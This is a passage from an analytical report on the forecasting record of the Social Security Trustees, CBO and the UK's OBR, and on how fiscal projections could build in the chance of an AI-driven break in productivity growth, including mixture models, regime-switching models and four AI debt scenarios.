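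Goss gives a very different number, attributing over 80 percent of the worsening since 1983 to unexpected economic experience. He doesn't show the calculation, but it probably leaves out the moving window. In the 2023 version of the breakdown, which Huston reproduces, the balance had fallen by 3.62 percent of payroll, of which the window accounted for 2.32 and economic changes for 1.07. Without the window, the economic share is 82 percent. This share is a poor guide to how much economic error to expect, because the same calculation with the 2026 figures gives only 47 percent. The share fell because lower fertility, lower immigration and new laws have worsened the balance since the 2023 version, while economic revisions improved it slightly.

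The biggest economic error in the projections was in how earnings growth would be distributed. Goss reports that average earnings rose more than expected between 1983 and 2000, but real earnings grew by 62 percent for the top 6 percent of workers and by 17 percent for everyone else. Much of the growth was therefore in earnings above the payroll tax ceiling. The deep recession of 2007 to 2009 and the slow recovery weakened the program's finances further.

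### Why some measures look too accurate

Huston compares the projections in the Trustees' reports since 1983 with actual results up to 2022. The table gives the average size of the error, in either direction, as a percentage.

| Measure | 1 year ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income as a share of taxable payroll | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Cost as a share of taxable payroll | 1.4 | 7.2 | 8.0 |
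| Workers per beneficiary | 0.9 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| Reserve relative to annual cost | 2.5 | 22.4 | 40.2 |

The income figures look impressive mostly because nearly all the income comes from a payroll tax whose rate Congress sets. If taxable wages turned out half as large as projected, revenue would halve too, and income as a share of payroll would barely change. This measure would therefore miss the sort of error that a falling labour share would cause.

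The reserve is a harder test because errors in income and cost accumulate in it each year. The 20-year averages come from only six to nine projections each, and those projections cover overlapping years. Nobody can yet check a full 75-year projection made after the 1983 reform.

Errors in growth forecasts also affect projections of Social Security's balance less than one might expect. Goss, Glenn and colleagues (2016), in *Human Longevity and Implications for Social Security Actuarial Status*, point out that earnings growth moves revenue and cost in the same direction, though with different lags. Changes in the age of the population don't have this offset. Past projections of the balance can therefore have had only modest errors even if the growth forecasts had large ones.

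### Errors in one direction

In *Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in US Social Security Administration Forecasts*, Kashin, King and Soneji (2015) compared forecasts of up to ten years ahead in the Trustees' reports from 1978 to 2013 with the actual results. Until about 2000, the errors fell on both sides of zero. After that, the errors grew, and most of them made the programme look healthier than it turned out to be. Many results also fell outside the range between the low-cost and high-cost assumptions.

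One reason was that the Trustees underestimated life expectancy. In 2005, they projected that a man aged 65 in 2010 would live another 16.6 years. The actual figure was 17.9, which meant roughly 151,000 more men drawing benefits than projected. Only one of the 29 ranges the Trustees published for this figure contained the actual value. They also overestimated births in 2010 by about 8 percent.

The actuaries replied that the trend had changed. According to *Accuracy of Mortality Projections in Trustees Reports* (Goss, Wade and colleagues, 2015), death rates began to fall faster after about 1999, so projections based mainly on earlier data underestimated the improvement. By about 2013, the projections reflected the new pace more fully. This is only a partial defence, because by this account the actuaries took more than a decade to adjust.

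Goss has also called the 1983 mortality projections extremely accurate. Goss and the critics can both be right, because errors for men and women can offset each other. Kashin and colleagues found that some forecasts in the mid-1980s predicted that men would die earlier than they did and that women would live longer than they did, and the two errors roughly cancelled out in the combined figure.

Meyerson (2015) found in *Uncertainty in Financial Projections of Social Security* that assuming the faster gains in life expectancy that outside experts recommended would make the Social Security reserve run out only one or two years sooner. Charles Blahous, a trustee at the time, wrote for the Mercatus Center that the critics' facts were essentially correct but that he disagreed with many of their interpretations.

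The long run of one-sided errors is also weaker evidence than it looks, because one shock can produce dozens of errors in the same direction. The reports from 2001 to 2007 all contained forecasts for 2009 and 2010, and all missed the same recession. Kashin and colleagues show that the mortality errors began well before the recession, so the recession doesn't explain all of the errors. But the expected depletion date has hardly changed since their study, going from 2033 in the 2014 report to 2034 in the 2026 report.

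Kashin and colleagues also examined 110 estimates of how proposed reforms would affect Social Security. In 42 percent of them, the estimated effect was smaller than the average forecasting error since 2000. These estimates can still be informative, because an error in the baseline usually affects projections with and without the reform in much the same way. Baseline errors would matter more in an AI scenario, where a higher payroll tax, for example, could raise much less revenue if wages shrank.

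### The American boom

US productivity growth roughly doubled in 1995, to about 2.5 percent a year, and stayed there for a decade. Adding up the economic revisions that Chu and Burkhalter list for each report shows how the Trustees responded.

| Trustees' reports | Combined effect of economic revisions on the 75-year balance (% of payroll) |
|---|---|
| 1984–1996 | −0.83 |
| 1997–2002 | +0.65 |
| 2003–2008 | −0.14 |
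| 2009–2020 | −0.83 |
| 2021–2026 | +0.26 |

The first upgrade came in 1997, two years into the boom, and was only 0.06 points. Larger ones followed from 1998 to 2000, and the Social Security Trustees were still improving their economic assumptions in 2002. Between 2003 and 2020, they more than reversed these upgrades. Productivity explains only part of these changes. For example, the Trustees attribute most of the 1999 improvement to a better method of measuring consumer prices, and lower interest rates explain some of the later downgrades.

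CBO was also slow to recognize the faster growth of the late 1990s, and its projections had larger consequences. In January 1997 it expected the economy to grow by about 2 percent a year over the next decade and the federal deficit to reach $188 billion in 2002. But the economy grew by more than 4 percent a year through 2000, when the government ran a surplus of $236 billion. By January 2001, CBO was projecting growth of about 3 percent a year and surpluses totaling $5.6 trillion from 2002 to 2011.

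The projected surplus was so large for several reasons. An extra percentage point of annual growth makes an economy about 10 percent bigger after ten years. With federal revenue at about 20 percent of GDP, that adds 2 percent of GDP a year in revenue by the end of the decade. CBO also expected revenue to stay near that share, the highest since the Second World War, although much of the increase had come from rising stock prices and top incomes. In the baseline, discretionary spending grew only with inflation, so it shrank relative to GDP. Each year's surplus also reduced the next year's interest bill.

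The government ran deficits totalling $6.1 trillion instead of the projected $5.6 trillion surplus, a difference of $11.7 trillion. In a 2012 review, CBO attributed a little over 70 percent of the difference to legislation, including tax cuts, war spending and the added interest. It attributed the rest to economic and technical changes, which came to more than $3 trillion, over half the projected surplus. Technical changes are those that come from neither new laws nor a new economic forecast, such as collecting less tax than expected from the same income.

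Productivity growth held up at first, averaging 2.18 percent a year from 2001 to 2007, according to the Social Security Administration, faster than in the previous business cycle. The 2001 recession and the fall in share prices reduced revenue first, and the financial crisis did far more damage later. CBO's main economic mistake was probably to treat the revenue of the boom years as normal.

The 70 percent share for legislation probably understates the cost of that mistake. In January 2001 Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan told the Senate that the projected surpluses were large enough to allow a tax cut, and Congress passed one within months. Some of the legislation was therefore a response to the projection. If official projections showed a surplus from AI, Congress could again cut taxes before the money arrived.

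CBO's pessimistic 1997 projection was, by coincidence, nearly right for 2002, when the deficit was $158 billion. Judging CBO on that year alone would make its forecasts look very accurate.

### Britain's missing recovery

Before the financial crisis, output per hour in Britain grew by about 2 percent a year. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which the government founded in 2010, at first assumed that growth would return to roughly that rate within a few years. When growth didn't recover, the OBR pushed back the date but still expected it to return to nearly that rate. At 2 percent a year, output per hour would have risen by 15 percent between 2010 and 2017, but it rose by perhaps a third of that.

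In November 2017, nine years after the financial crisis, the OBR stopped assuming that productivity growth would fully recover and cut its assumed growth rate by an average of 0.7 percentage points a year. The OBR had some reason to wait, since productivity had usually recovered after earlier recessions. But that reason became weaker each year, and the OBR revised its forecasts by less than the evidence warranted.

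The Office for Budget Responsibility made another cut in November 2025, lowering its forecast of GDP growth by 0.3 percentage points, to an average of 1.5 percent a year, because it expected lower underlying productivity growth. It had earlier estimated that reducing productivity growth by half a point would add about £50 billion to borrowing after five years, so a cut of this size might have added about £30 billion. But before counting any new policies, its forecast for borrowing in 2029-30 rose by only £6 billion.

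Higher inflation and faster wage growth explain much of the difference. Cash GDP was only about 1 percent lower than in the previous forecast, and more of it went to wages and consumer spending, which Britain taxes relatively heavily. Frozen tax thresholds also raised revenue. Forecast revenue for 2029-30 rose by £16 billion, and forecast spending rose by £22 billion. The composition of income therefore mattered nearly as much as growth. AI could have the opposite effect, speeding up growth while reducing the share of income that goes to wages.

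The OBR's 2025 cut to its productivity assumption, made after 15 years of disappointing figures, may have been too large. Later revisions to the British figures for hours worked suggest that output per hour has been higher than the OBR thought.

The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) checks older forecasts of borrowing in 2024-25, which came to £152 billion.

| Forecast made in | Forecast borrowing (£ billion) | Spending above forecast (£ billion) | Revenue above forecast (£ billion) |
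|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 (central scenario) | 116 | 216 | 180 |
| March 2023 | 85 | 101 | 35 |
| March 2024 | 87 | 64 | 0 |

The oldest forecast came closest, but only because its errors in spending and revenue roughly cancelled out. The OBR made it in the first months of the pandemic and did not foresee the inflation that followed, which raised both by similar amounts. The forecast from March 2024, made only a year ahead, was out by £65 billion because inflation and interest rates stayed higher than the OBR expected and a new government decided to spend more on public services.

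Productivity plays a small part in this evaluation. The Office for Budget Responsibility thinks higher energy prices may have contributed to weak productivity growth but can't separate their effect from other causes. Over one or two years, price shocks and policy changes affect the public finances much more than any plausible error in trend productivity growth would. Errors in the trend become the larger source of error only later, as they compound, and the OBR has not existed long enough for anyone to check a 50-year projection.

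Even short-term forecast revisions are large compared with the margins governments leave against their budget targets. In November 2025, the UK government had £22 billion to spare against its main target for 2029-30. The OBR revises its forecast of borrowing that far ahead by an average of £21 billion from one forecast to the next.

### Errors about who works

British employment grew much more than the OBR expected in the 2010s. Net migration was higher than forecast, and more older people stayed in work, particularly women, whose state pension age was rising from 60. The additional workers partly offset lower-than-expected productivity, so the error in the GDP forecasts was moderate even though the errors in employment and productivity were both large. Japan's 2024 pension review similarly found more women and older people in work than expected.

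In the United States, the 1983 projection put the number of workers per Social Security beneficiary at 2.74 in 2015, and the actual number was 2.82, according to Goss. The population was younger than projected, with 24.7 people aged 65 or over for every 100 of working age instead of 26.1. The ratio of working-age people to older people was therefore nearly 6 percent higher than projected, but the ratio of workers to beneficiaries was only about 3 percent higher. Fewer working-age people had jobs than the age structure implied, or more people claimed benefits.

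Projections that extend a past trend can miss when it ends. The labor force participation rate of American women rose for half a century, peaked at 60 percent in 1999 and then gradually fell. A model fitted to data from the 1970s and 1980s would have projected a longer rise.

Migration affects projections through the methods used to estimate it as well as the number of migrants. In 1985, the Social Security Trustees changed how they estimated immigrants' ages, which was the main reason the 75-year balance fell by 0.35 percent of payroll that year. In 2008, new methods and assumptions for immigration were the main reason the balance improved by 0.26 percent of payroll. Both changes were larger than the improvement from economic revisions in any single year of the productivity boom.

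In Britain and Japan, official projections underestimated employment because more people wanted jobs than expected and employers hired them. None of these episodes shows how accurate projections would be if employers' demand for workers fell permanently. Failing to foresee such a fall is the labour force error that matters most for AI.

### Would other forecasters have done better?

The official agencies have been about as accurate as each other and as private forecasters. Mark Warshawsky of AEI, cited by Huston, compared the projections of Social Security's finances three and five years ahead that CBO and the Trustees made between 2011 and 2021, and found neither clearly more accurate. CBO's reviews of its own economic forecasts have generally found errors about as large as those of the Blue Chip consensus, an average of some 50 private forecasts. Most private forecasters also missed the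 start of the 1990s boom.

Britain is a partial exception. By early 2025, the OBR was more optimistic about medium-term growth than most outside forecasters, so its November downgrade brought its forecast closer to theirs. But in the early 2010s, the Bank of England and many private forecasters had also expected a recovery.

Long-term comparisons with private forecasters are rare because few of them published 30-year projections decades ago. A simple rule that needs no judgement makes a better benchmark. The Social Security Administration's productivity figures for each business cycle allow a comparison of two such rules. The first assumes that growth in the next cycle will equal growth in the last one, and the second assumes that it will equal the average since 1969.

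| Cycle | Actual growth (% a year) | Last cycle's growth | Average since 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–1990 | 1.40 | 1.06 | 1.69 |
| 1990–2001 | 1.84 | 1.40 | 1.54 |
| 2001–2007 | 2.18 | 1.84 | 1.64 |
| 2007–2019 | 1.20 | 2.18 | 1.73 |
| 2019–2024 (incomplete) | 1.90 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Average error (points) | | 0.56 | 0.39 |

The long average does better, which supports the Trustees' method. It was still wrong by about 0.4 percentage points on average, while the Trustees' low-cost and high-cost rates are only 0.3 points from their central rate. Their range is for a 65-year average, so the comparison isn't exact. The test also makes both rules look slightly more accurate than they would have been, because it uses revised data that nobody had at the time.

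The long average was more accurate because fast and slow periods alternated. If growth had moved permanently to a new level, the older data would have kept the average away from that level for decades. The cycle of 1973 to 1979 comes closest to such a case. Based on the previous cycle, both rules would have projected 2.64 percent growth, but the actual rate was 1.06 percent. Productivity growth has not reached 2.64 percent over a full cycle since.

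### Late in both directions

Agencies were late to recognise the slowdown of the 1970s, the boom of the 1990s, the British stagnation after 2008 and the faster fall in American death rates. They took about two to five years to recognise the boom and closer to ten to recognise the British stagnation. More pessimistic projections would have been more accurate for Britain but less accurate for the United States, so consistently leaning in one direction would not have helped.

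Much of the delay is unavoidable, because productivity growth varies a lot from year to year. Suppose its standard deviation around the trend is 1.2 percentage points, a plausible figure for the United States, and an agency wants a new average to differ from the old trend by two standard errors before it changes its assumption. The time it needs is then:

years of data = (2 × 1.2 / size of the change)<sup>2</sup>

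A change of 1 percentage point takes about six years to detect, and a change of half a point takes 23 years, which is longer than most booms last. Data revisions add to the delay. An agency that reacted faster would often respond to noise, as the rule based on the last cycle did in 2007.

The same formula suggests that if AI raised growth by 5 percentage points, agencies would notice the change in a single year's data. It would be harder to judge whether the increase would last, as the Social Security Trustees found after the pandemic. In 2021 they lowered the expected level of potential GDP by about 1 percent. In 2022 they noted that GDP, employment and earnings had recovered much faster than they had assumed. In 2023 they lowered potential GDP again, by about 3 percent from 2026 onwards. Productivity growth from 2019 to 2024 was nevertheless above its long-run average.

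Agencies also revise some assumptions much later than others. Labour's share of American GDP fell between 1999 and 2024, and the Trustees lowered their long-run assumption about it in the 2025 report. They still expect the share to recover. If AI reduces the labour share, they may be slower to accept that than a change in productivity growth.

An agency can use its past errors to estimate roughly how wrong it is likely to be when growth moves by a point or so, but they are very little help in estimating the chance of a much larger change. Official US productivity data cover about seven full decades, and none of them contains a jump in growth of several percentage points. If the chance of such a jump were *p* in each decade, and decades were independent, the probability of seeing none would be (1 − *p*)<sup>7</sup>. That falls below 5 percent only when *p* is above about 35 percent. The record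 is therefore consistent with a chance of one in a thousand per decade, and also with one in four.

Longer series don't help much. The British data back to the 1760s include only one relevant break, the industrial revolution, which played out over about a century. Nobody can estimate a frequency from one event, especially for a technology that might spread much faster. The calculation also assumes that the coming decades will resemble past ones, which people who expect transformative AI dispute. An agency that wants to estimate the probability of such a break can't get that probability from its own forecasting record, so it will need evidence about AI, such as what systems can do and how quickly firms adopt them.

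## Stochastic projections and why they leave out transformative AI

Low-cost and high-cost alternatives come without probabilities. To supply them, some agencies run stochastic projections, simulating hundreds or thousands of futures and reporting the range that contains, say, 95 percent of them. This range mostly measures how far ordinary fluctuations would move the result if long-run averages stayed close to the agency's central assumptions, rather than how uncertain the future is overall.

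### How the Trustees' simulations work

Social Security's actuaries have published simulations since 2003. *A Stochastic Model of the Long-Range Financial Status of the OASDI Program* (Bye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) documents the version used for the 2023 Trustees' report.

The actuaries start by fitting equations to the history of 55 variables. Forty-two of these are rates of improvement in death rates, by age and sex. The others cover fertility, immigration, unemployment, inflation, interest rates, wage growth and disability. A typical equation has this form:

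value this year = central value + persistence × last year's deviation from the central value + random shock

The persistence for temporary and unlawful immigration is 0.66. If 300,000 more people than expected arrive one year, the equation predicts about 198,000 more than expected the next year and 131,000 the year after, before any new shocks.

Unemployment, inflation and interest rates affect each other, so the actuaries estimate them together, using data from 1961 to 2020. Wage growth depends on unemployment in the same year and the year before. In the data from 1968 to 2020, that relationship explains only 10 percent of the variation in wage growth, and the model treats the rest as random.

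For each of the next 75 years, a computer then draws a shock to every variable, similar in size to past shocks. It runs the resulting values through a version of the Trustees' ordinary projection model to calculate the programme's costs and revenue. After 5,000 repetitions, the actuaries sort the results and read off the percentiles.

Each equation is centered on the Trustees' intermediate assumption rather than the variable's historical average. Bye and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a shock such as the pandemic then changes the projections less from one report to the next. Since 2021, each simulation has also had its own long-run averages, which differ somewhat from the intermediate assumptions. The actuaries phase in these differences over ten years. Their size reflects the uncertainty in estimating an average from a few decades of data.

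### The 2026 ranges

| | Low-cost to high-cost | 80% of simulations | 95% of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year the reserve runs out | 2048 to 2032 | 2037 to 2033 | 2039 to 2032 |
| 75-year balance (% of payroll) | −0.64 to −9.42 | −2.75 to −6.47 | −1.86 to −7.87 |
| Annual cost in 2100 (% of payroll) | 12.99 to 32.51 | 15.94 to 27.47 | 13.79 to 32.43 |

The median simulation has a 75-year balance of −4.38 percent of payroll and a reserve that runs out in 2034, almost the same as the intermediate projection.

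The 95 percent range for the 75-year balance is about a third narrower than the gap between the low-cost and high-cost alternatives, although the two ranges nearly match for annual costs. The Social Security Administration gives two reasons for the narrower range. First, everything that raises costs happens together in the high-cost alternative, whereas in a simulation low fertility might coincide with fast wage growth. Second, the high-cost alternative stays unfavorable for all 75 years, while simulated costs fluctuate, so few simulations stay near the edge of the range.

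Four economic variables account for about a third of the variation in the 75-year balance. When Bye and colleagues let only those four vary, the standard deviation of the balance was 0.84 percent of payroll. It was 0.82 with only fertility varying, 0.76 with only death rates varying, and 1.51 with everything varying.

The 2023 version had a median balance of −3.69 percent, so the median worsened by 0.69 points in three years. That is almost half the standard deviation meant to describe uncertainty over 75 years. Some of the change came from new laws and moving the 75-year window, neither of which the simulations are meant to cover.

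### Lee and Tuljapurkar, and CBO

Ronald Lee, an economist and demographer at Berkeley, and the mathematical demographer Shripad Tuljapurkar developed much of the stochastic approach in the 1990s. They objected that high and low scenarios combine assumptions in ways that have no consistent probability. A scenario with low fertility every year for 75 years might be very unlikely, even if low fertility in any single year is not.

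They began with population. For death rates, they used a method Lee had developed with Lawrence Carter, in which a single index drives mortality at every age and drifts downwards with random shocks. They then added fertility, productivity growth and interest rates, and used the simulated populations to project Social Security's finances. They tied the long-run averages of productivity growth and interest rates to official assumptions, as the actuaries do now.

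CBO published its own stochastic analysis of Social Security in 2001. In the 2010s, its reports on the programme's long-term finances gave the range that contained 80 percent of 500 simulations. CBO varied TFP growth and calculated wages from it, while the actuaries vary wage growth directly. CBO also centred its simulations on a main projection.

For the whole federal budget, CBO's recent long-term reports on uncertainty have used scenarios. *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios* (Congressional Budget Office, 2025) contains eight, six of which vary economic conditions. The scenarios show how much a given change would affect the budget, but not how likely that change is. In the 2023 edition, for example, projected debt in 2053 was 181 percent of GDP in the baseline, 231 percent with higher interest rates and 143 percent with lower ones, according to the Committee for Responsible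 Federal Budget's *CBO's Alternative Long-Term Budget Projections*.

### Why a break in trend gets almost no weight

Wage growth in the Trustees' simulations is volatile from year to year. In 2097, 95 percent of simulations have real wage growth between −2.2 and 4.4 percent, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. But good and bad years cancel out. If the shocks were independent, the standard deviation of a 75-year average would be:

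1.7 / √75 ≈ 0.2 points

That would put 95 percent of the averages between about 0.8 and 1.6 percent. Bye and colleagues report almost the same range, 0.74 to 1.58 percent, for simulations that all share the same long-run average. Fixing the long-run average therefore makes the range very narrow, however volatile individual years are.

Giving each simulation its own average widens the range to 0.60 to 1.74 percent. But this accounts only for the error in estimating one constant average from 53 years of data, not for the possibility that the average will change.

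The wider range implies a standard deviation of about 0.29 points around a median of 1.17 percent. If AI added 0.8 points a year for the whole period, the highest effect that Britain's OBR cites, wage growth would average about 2.0 percent. Only about 15 of the 5,000 simulations would be expected to exceed that. Closing the programme's 75-year shortfall would take wage growth of roughly 3.5 percent a year, which is eight standard deviations above the median. The model would produce growth that high less than once in a trillion simulations.

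A probability that small is not credible. It comes from assuming that wage growth will fluctuate around one average, as it roughly did after 1968.

The simulations also leave out the other ways AI could affect the programme. Labour force participation has no random shocks of its own, and labour's share of GDP is not among the 55 variables. Unemployment does vary, but its 75-year average stays between 3.9 and 5.4 percent in 95 percent of simulations, so decades of mass unemployment are practically impossible in the model.

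The Social Security Trustees acknowledge much of this. They write that the future will probably bring "substantial shifts that are not fully reflected" in the historical data, and that the true range might be larger. But this warning is in an appendix, and they don't estimate how much larger the range might be.

### Letting the long-run growth rate vary

Two research projects treat the long-run growth rate as unknown or able to drift. The first, *An Econometric Model of International Long-Run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson 2019), uses GDP per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. The National Academy of Sciences had recommended an earlier version of the paper's method for estimating the long-term costs of climate change.

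They first strip out fluctuations shorter than about 15 years, which removes recessions and booms. They then split each country's GDP per person into a common factor, which follows the rich countries, and the country's own gap from it. The common factor grows at a rate that changes slowly:

growth rate this year = average + persistence × last year's deviation from the average + shock

The equation resembles the actuaries' in form but applies to the trend. Müller and colleagues assume that half of a deviation takes 50 to 150 years to fade, so a shock to the trend can affect growth throughout a fiscal projection.

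For the United States, they find a two-thirds chance that growth in GDP per person will average between 0.6 and 2.7 percent a year over the next 50 years. Over 100 years, the range is 0.7 to 2.6 percent. Averaging over a longer period reduces the uncertainty only slightly, because a drifting trend doesn't cancel out the way yearly shocks do.

The width of these ranges depends heavily on judgement. The key quantity is how much the trend growth rate varies over the very long run, and 118 years of data contain little information about it. Müller and colleagues therefore choose a prior, a range of plausible values set before looking at the data, and the data barely change it. When they move the prior towards larger values, the growth ranges widen and the median falls. They acknowledge this and invite readers who disagree with their prior to substitute their own.

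They also tested how well the model would have predicted the past. When fitted to data up to 1977, it was too optimistic about how individual countries would do relative to the rich-country average, and about half of them ended up in the bottom quarter of their predicted range. Forecasts from 1987 and 1997 did reasonably well.

In the second project, *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018) surveyed economists about growth up to 2100 and compared their answers with a statistical model of long-run trends. Their main estimate is that world GDP per person will grow by 2.1 percent a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. They consider growth much more uncertain than existing forecasts implied, and mention American social insurance as one area where this uncertainty matters.

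The last two columns of this table treat each distribution as normal.

| Source | Measure | Two-thirds range (% a year) | Chance of averaging at least 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bye and colleagues | US real wages, 75 years | 0.9 to 1.5 | Practically zero |
| Müller and colleagues | US GDP per person, 100 years | 0.7 to 2.6 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| Christensen and colleagues | World GDP per person, 90 years | 1.0 to 3.2 | About 1 in 240 |

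The comparison is rough because the measures differ, but both research projects have ranges more than three times as wide as the actuaries'. Very fast growth would be more likely than a normal distribution implies if the distributions have fatter tails, as Müller and colleagues' distribution seems to.

Even so, neither project was designed to estimate the chance of an AI-driven break. Müller and colleagues use a century of data in which no leading economy had such a break, and Christensen and colleagues published their survey in 2018, before the current generation of AI systems. Analysts may also trim the extremes. *The Social Cost of Carbon* uses the growth paths from Müller and colleagues, and an appendix describes the tails of those paths as "quite wide" and explains how the economists censored them. That may be sensible for growth rates that drift to absurd levels over 300 years, but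 the growth effects of any transformative AI would be in the same tail.

### A mixture of two futures

A mixture distribution is a simple way to include a break. The agency keeps its ordinary distribution, adds a separate one for a world with transformative AI, and gives each a probability.

Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that long-run productivity growth comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 1.6 percent and a standard deviation of 0.4. With a probability of 10 percent, it comes from one with a mean of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 1.5. The chance that growth falls below any rate *x* is then:

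0.9 × Φ((*x* − 1.6) / 0.4) + 0.1 × Φ((*x* − 5) / 1.5)

Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below the number in brackets. Solving for different percentiles gives:

| Productivity growth (% a year) | Ordinary growth only | With a 10% chance of a break |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Median | 1.60 | 1.65 |
| Mean | 1.60 | 1.94 |
| 90th percentile | 2.1 | 2.6 |
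| 95th percentile | 2.3 | 5.0 |

As in the earlier CBO example, the median hardly moves, but the 95th percentile more than doubles. Nearly all the ordinary futures have growth below 3 percent, so the top tenth of the distribution consists almost entirely of AI futures, and the 95th percentile falls in the middle of them. After 50 years, output per hour would be about three times today's level at 2.3 percent growth and more than eleven times at 5 percent.

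The upper percentiles, however, are very sensitive to the probability of a break. The 95th percentile stays at about 2.3 percent with a 2 percent chance of a break, but rises to 2.7 percent with a 5 percent chance, 5.0 percent with a 10 percent chance and 6.0 percent with a 20 percent chance. Two analysts who disagreed only about whether the chance was 5 or 10 percent would therefore publish very different ranges.

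### Regime-switching models

In the mixture above, the break either applies from the start or never happens, but a regime-switching model can let it happen at any time. In such a model, the economy is in one of several states, each with its own average growth rate, and each year it has some chance of moving to another. The economist James Hamilton used this method to model American recessions and expansions in 1989. Michael McGrane, an economist at CBO, published a regime-switching model of the unemployment rate in 2022.

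A model with two states fits American productivity growth since 1948 fairly well. Growth averages about 2.7 percent a year in the fast state and 1.3 percent in the slow one. Three switches in 76 years suggest a 4 percent chance of switching each year. If both states are equally likely at the start, the standard deviation of a 75-year average is about 0.36 points. This spread is wider than the actuaries' range for wages because a state can last for decades.

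But a model fitted this way can only simulate regimes the country has already had. Growth would almost never average much more than 2.7 percent, however many times the agency ran the model.

To include transformative AI, the agency would have to add a third state with a growth rate that it couldn't estimate from any data. Research on poor countries offers a partial precedent. Müller and colleagues describe models in which each country starts in a state where it doesn't catch up with the leading economies and may later move permanently into one where it does. An AI state could work the same way, although the leading economies can't copy existing technology as a country that is catching up can.

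Suppose growth is 1.6 percent a year until the break and 5 percent afterwards. A constant chance of about 0.14 percent a year gives a 10 percent chance of a break over 75 years. Half of the breaks come after about year 37, so the 95th percentile of average growth is about 3.3 percent, well below the mixture's 5.0.

If the 10 percent chance applied to each *decade*, a break would happen within 75 years in about 55 percent of simulations. The median would rise to 2.0 percent and the 95th percentile to about 4.8 percent. A probability that sounds modest over ten years can therefore become the main case in a Social Security projection, so an agency would need to specify the period.

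A new state would also have to change several variables at once. If an agency gave productivity, employment and the labour share independent 10 percent chances of a break, all three would break together in only one simulation in a thousand. If one cause would change all of them, the chance should be close to 10 percent. Using the past relationships between the variables wouldn't correct this, because post-war America has never combined very fast productivity growth with a lasting collapse in employment.

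### Would the probability be invented?

The obvious objection is that the 10 percent in these examples is invented. Past growth can't supply a better figure.

Other sources of evidence all have weaknesses. Experts can factor in current AI capabilities, as respondents did in a 2026 survey of AI's economic effects, but they have no track record of forecasting such breaks. Long-term interest rates should rise if investors expect to be much richer, but they also respond to inflation, government borrowing and central banks. Evidence about AI capabilities and adoption is more direct, but turning it into a growth rate requires an economic model, which people also dispute.

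The objection has more force for an official agency than for a researcher. Legislators accept an agency's numbers partly because other people can reproduce them, and politicians can easily press an agency to change a probability based on judgement. In the mixture, a 10 percent chance of a break raises mean growth by 0.34 percentage points. If wages kept up with productivity, the Trustees' sensitivity figures imply that this would improve the 75-year balance by about 0.65 percent of payroll, or a seventh of the shortfall, so a government that wanted to avoid raising taxes would have a reason to argue for a 20 percent chance instead.

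But leaving AI out is also a judgement. Fitting a single average to data since 1968 gives a break a probability of almost zero, which is harder to defend than 2 or 10 percent. Müller and colleagues face a similar problem with their prior. They publish results for several values, which seems better than hiding the choice.

Because the 95th percentile is sensitive to the assumed probability of a break, an agency could instead publish the chance that productivity growth will average more than 3 percent. In the mixture, that chance is about 4.6 percent if the probability of a break is 5 percent, and 9.1 percent if it is 10 percent. The chance rises almost in proportion to the probability of a break, so readers who disagree with the agency's probability can easily substitute their own.

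## Four AI scenarios for US federal debt over 30 years

Analysts can use scenarios to estimate how AI would affect a budget without first agreeing on how likely each scenario is. Dynan and colleagues did this for US federal debt in July 2026. Their four scenarios add larger AI effects to CBO's baseline, which already includes a small one. The scenario names in this table are shortened.

| | Shared growth | Unequal growth | Job churn | Gains to capital |
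|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added TFP growth in nonfarm business (points a year) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Workers displaced (%) | None | None | 2 | 6 |
| Who receives the additional income | Everyone, in proportion to current income | Top fifth of households | Top fifth of households | Capital owners in the top fifth |
| GDP after 30 years, compared with the baseline | 16% higher | 16% higher | 16% higher | 35% higher |
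| Debt after 30 years, compared with the baseline (points of GDP) | −39 | −49 | −49 | −49 |
| Debt after 30 years (% of GDP) | 136 | 126 | 126 | 126 |

Debt is 101 percent of GDP today and reaches 175 percent in the baseline. In all four scenarios, AI slows the rise but doesn't stop it. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* points out that even 126 percent would be higher than at any time in American history. The largest scenario adds about 1 percentage point a year to GDP growth, so none of the four is transformative in the sense of multiplying growth rates.

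### Where the 39 points come from

Dynan and colleagues adapted CBO's projections rather than building a new budget model. They noted how much CBO's 2025 scenario with faster TFP growth changed GDP, interest rates and each part of the budget, then applied those changes to the 2026 baseline. Their one substantial departure was to let discretionary spending grow with GDP in the later decades.

Faster growth then affects debt through four channels. It raises revenue, it reduces other spending relative to GDP, it shrinks existing debt relative to GDP, and it raises the interest rate the government pays. They combine the last two when they break down the result:

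| Source of the reduction in debt | Points of GDP |
|---|---|
| Spending other than interest grows more slowly than GDP | 30 |
| Revenue grows slightly faster than GDP | 2 |
| Existing debt shrinks relative to GDP, less the cost of higher interest rates | 7 |

Revenue contributes little because the figures are ratios to GDP. In dollars, the government would collect about 16 percent more in 2056, but GDP would also be 16 percent larger. Revenue lowers the ratio only through the small additional amount collected as people move into higher tax brackets.

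Spending contributes most because, under CBO's rules, much of it doesn't keep pace with GDP when economic growth speeds up. Discretionary spending probably accounts for about a fifth of the 30 points, and benefit programmes must account for the rest. CBO puts discretionary spending at 4.8 percent of GDP in 2036, and the same dollar amount would be about 4.6 percent of an economy 5 percent larger. A gap of 0.2 or 0.3 points that lasts for two more decades adds up to six or seven points of debt.

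An economy 16 percent larger would by itself reduce today's debt from 101 to 87 percent of GDP, but higher interest rates would offset about half of that reduction. Dynan and colleagues follow CBO in assuming that rates rise by roughly as much as TFP growth, but note that foreign investors could hold rates down, or that spending on computing and power stations could push them up further. If rates didn't change, debt would be another 12 percentage points lower.

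### Would Congress let spending fall behind?

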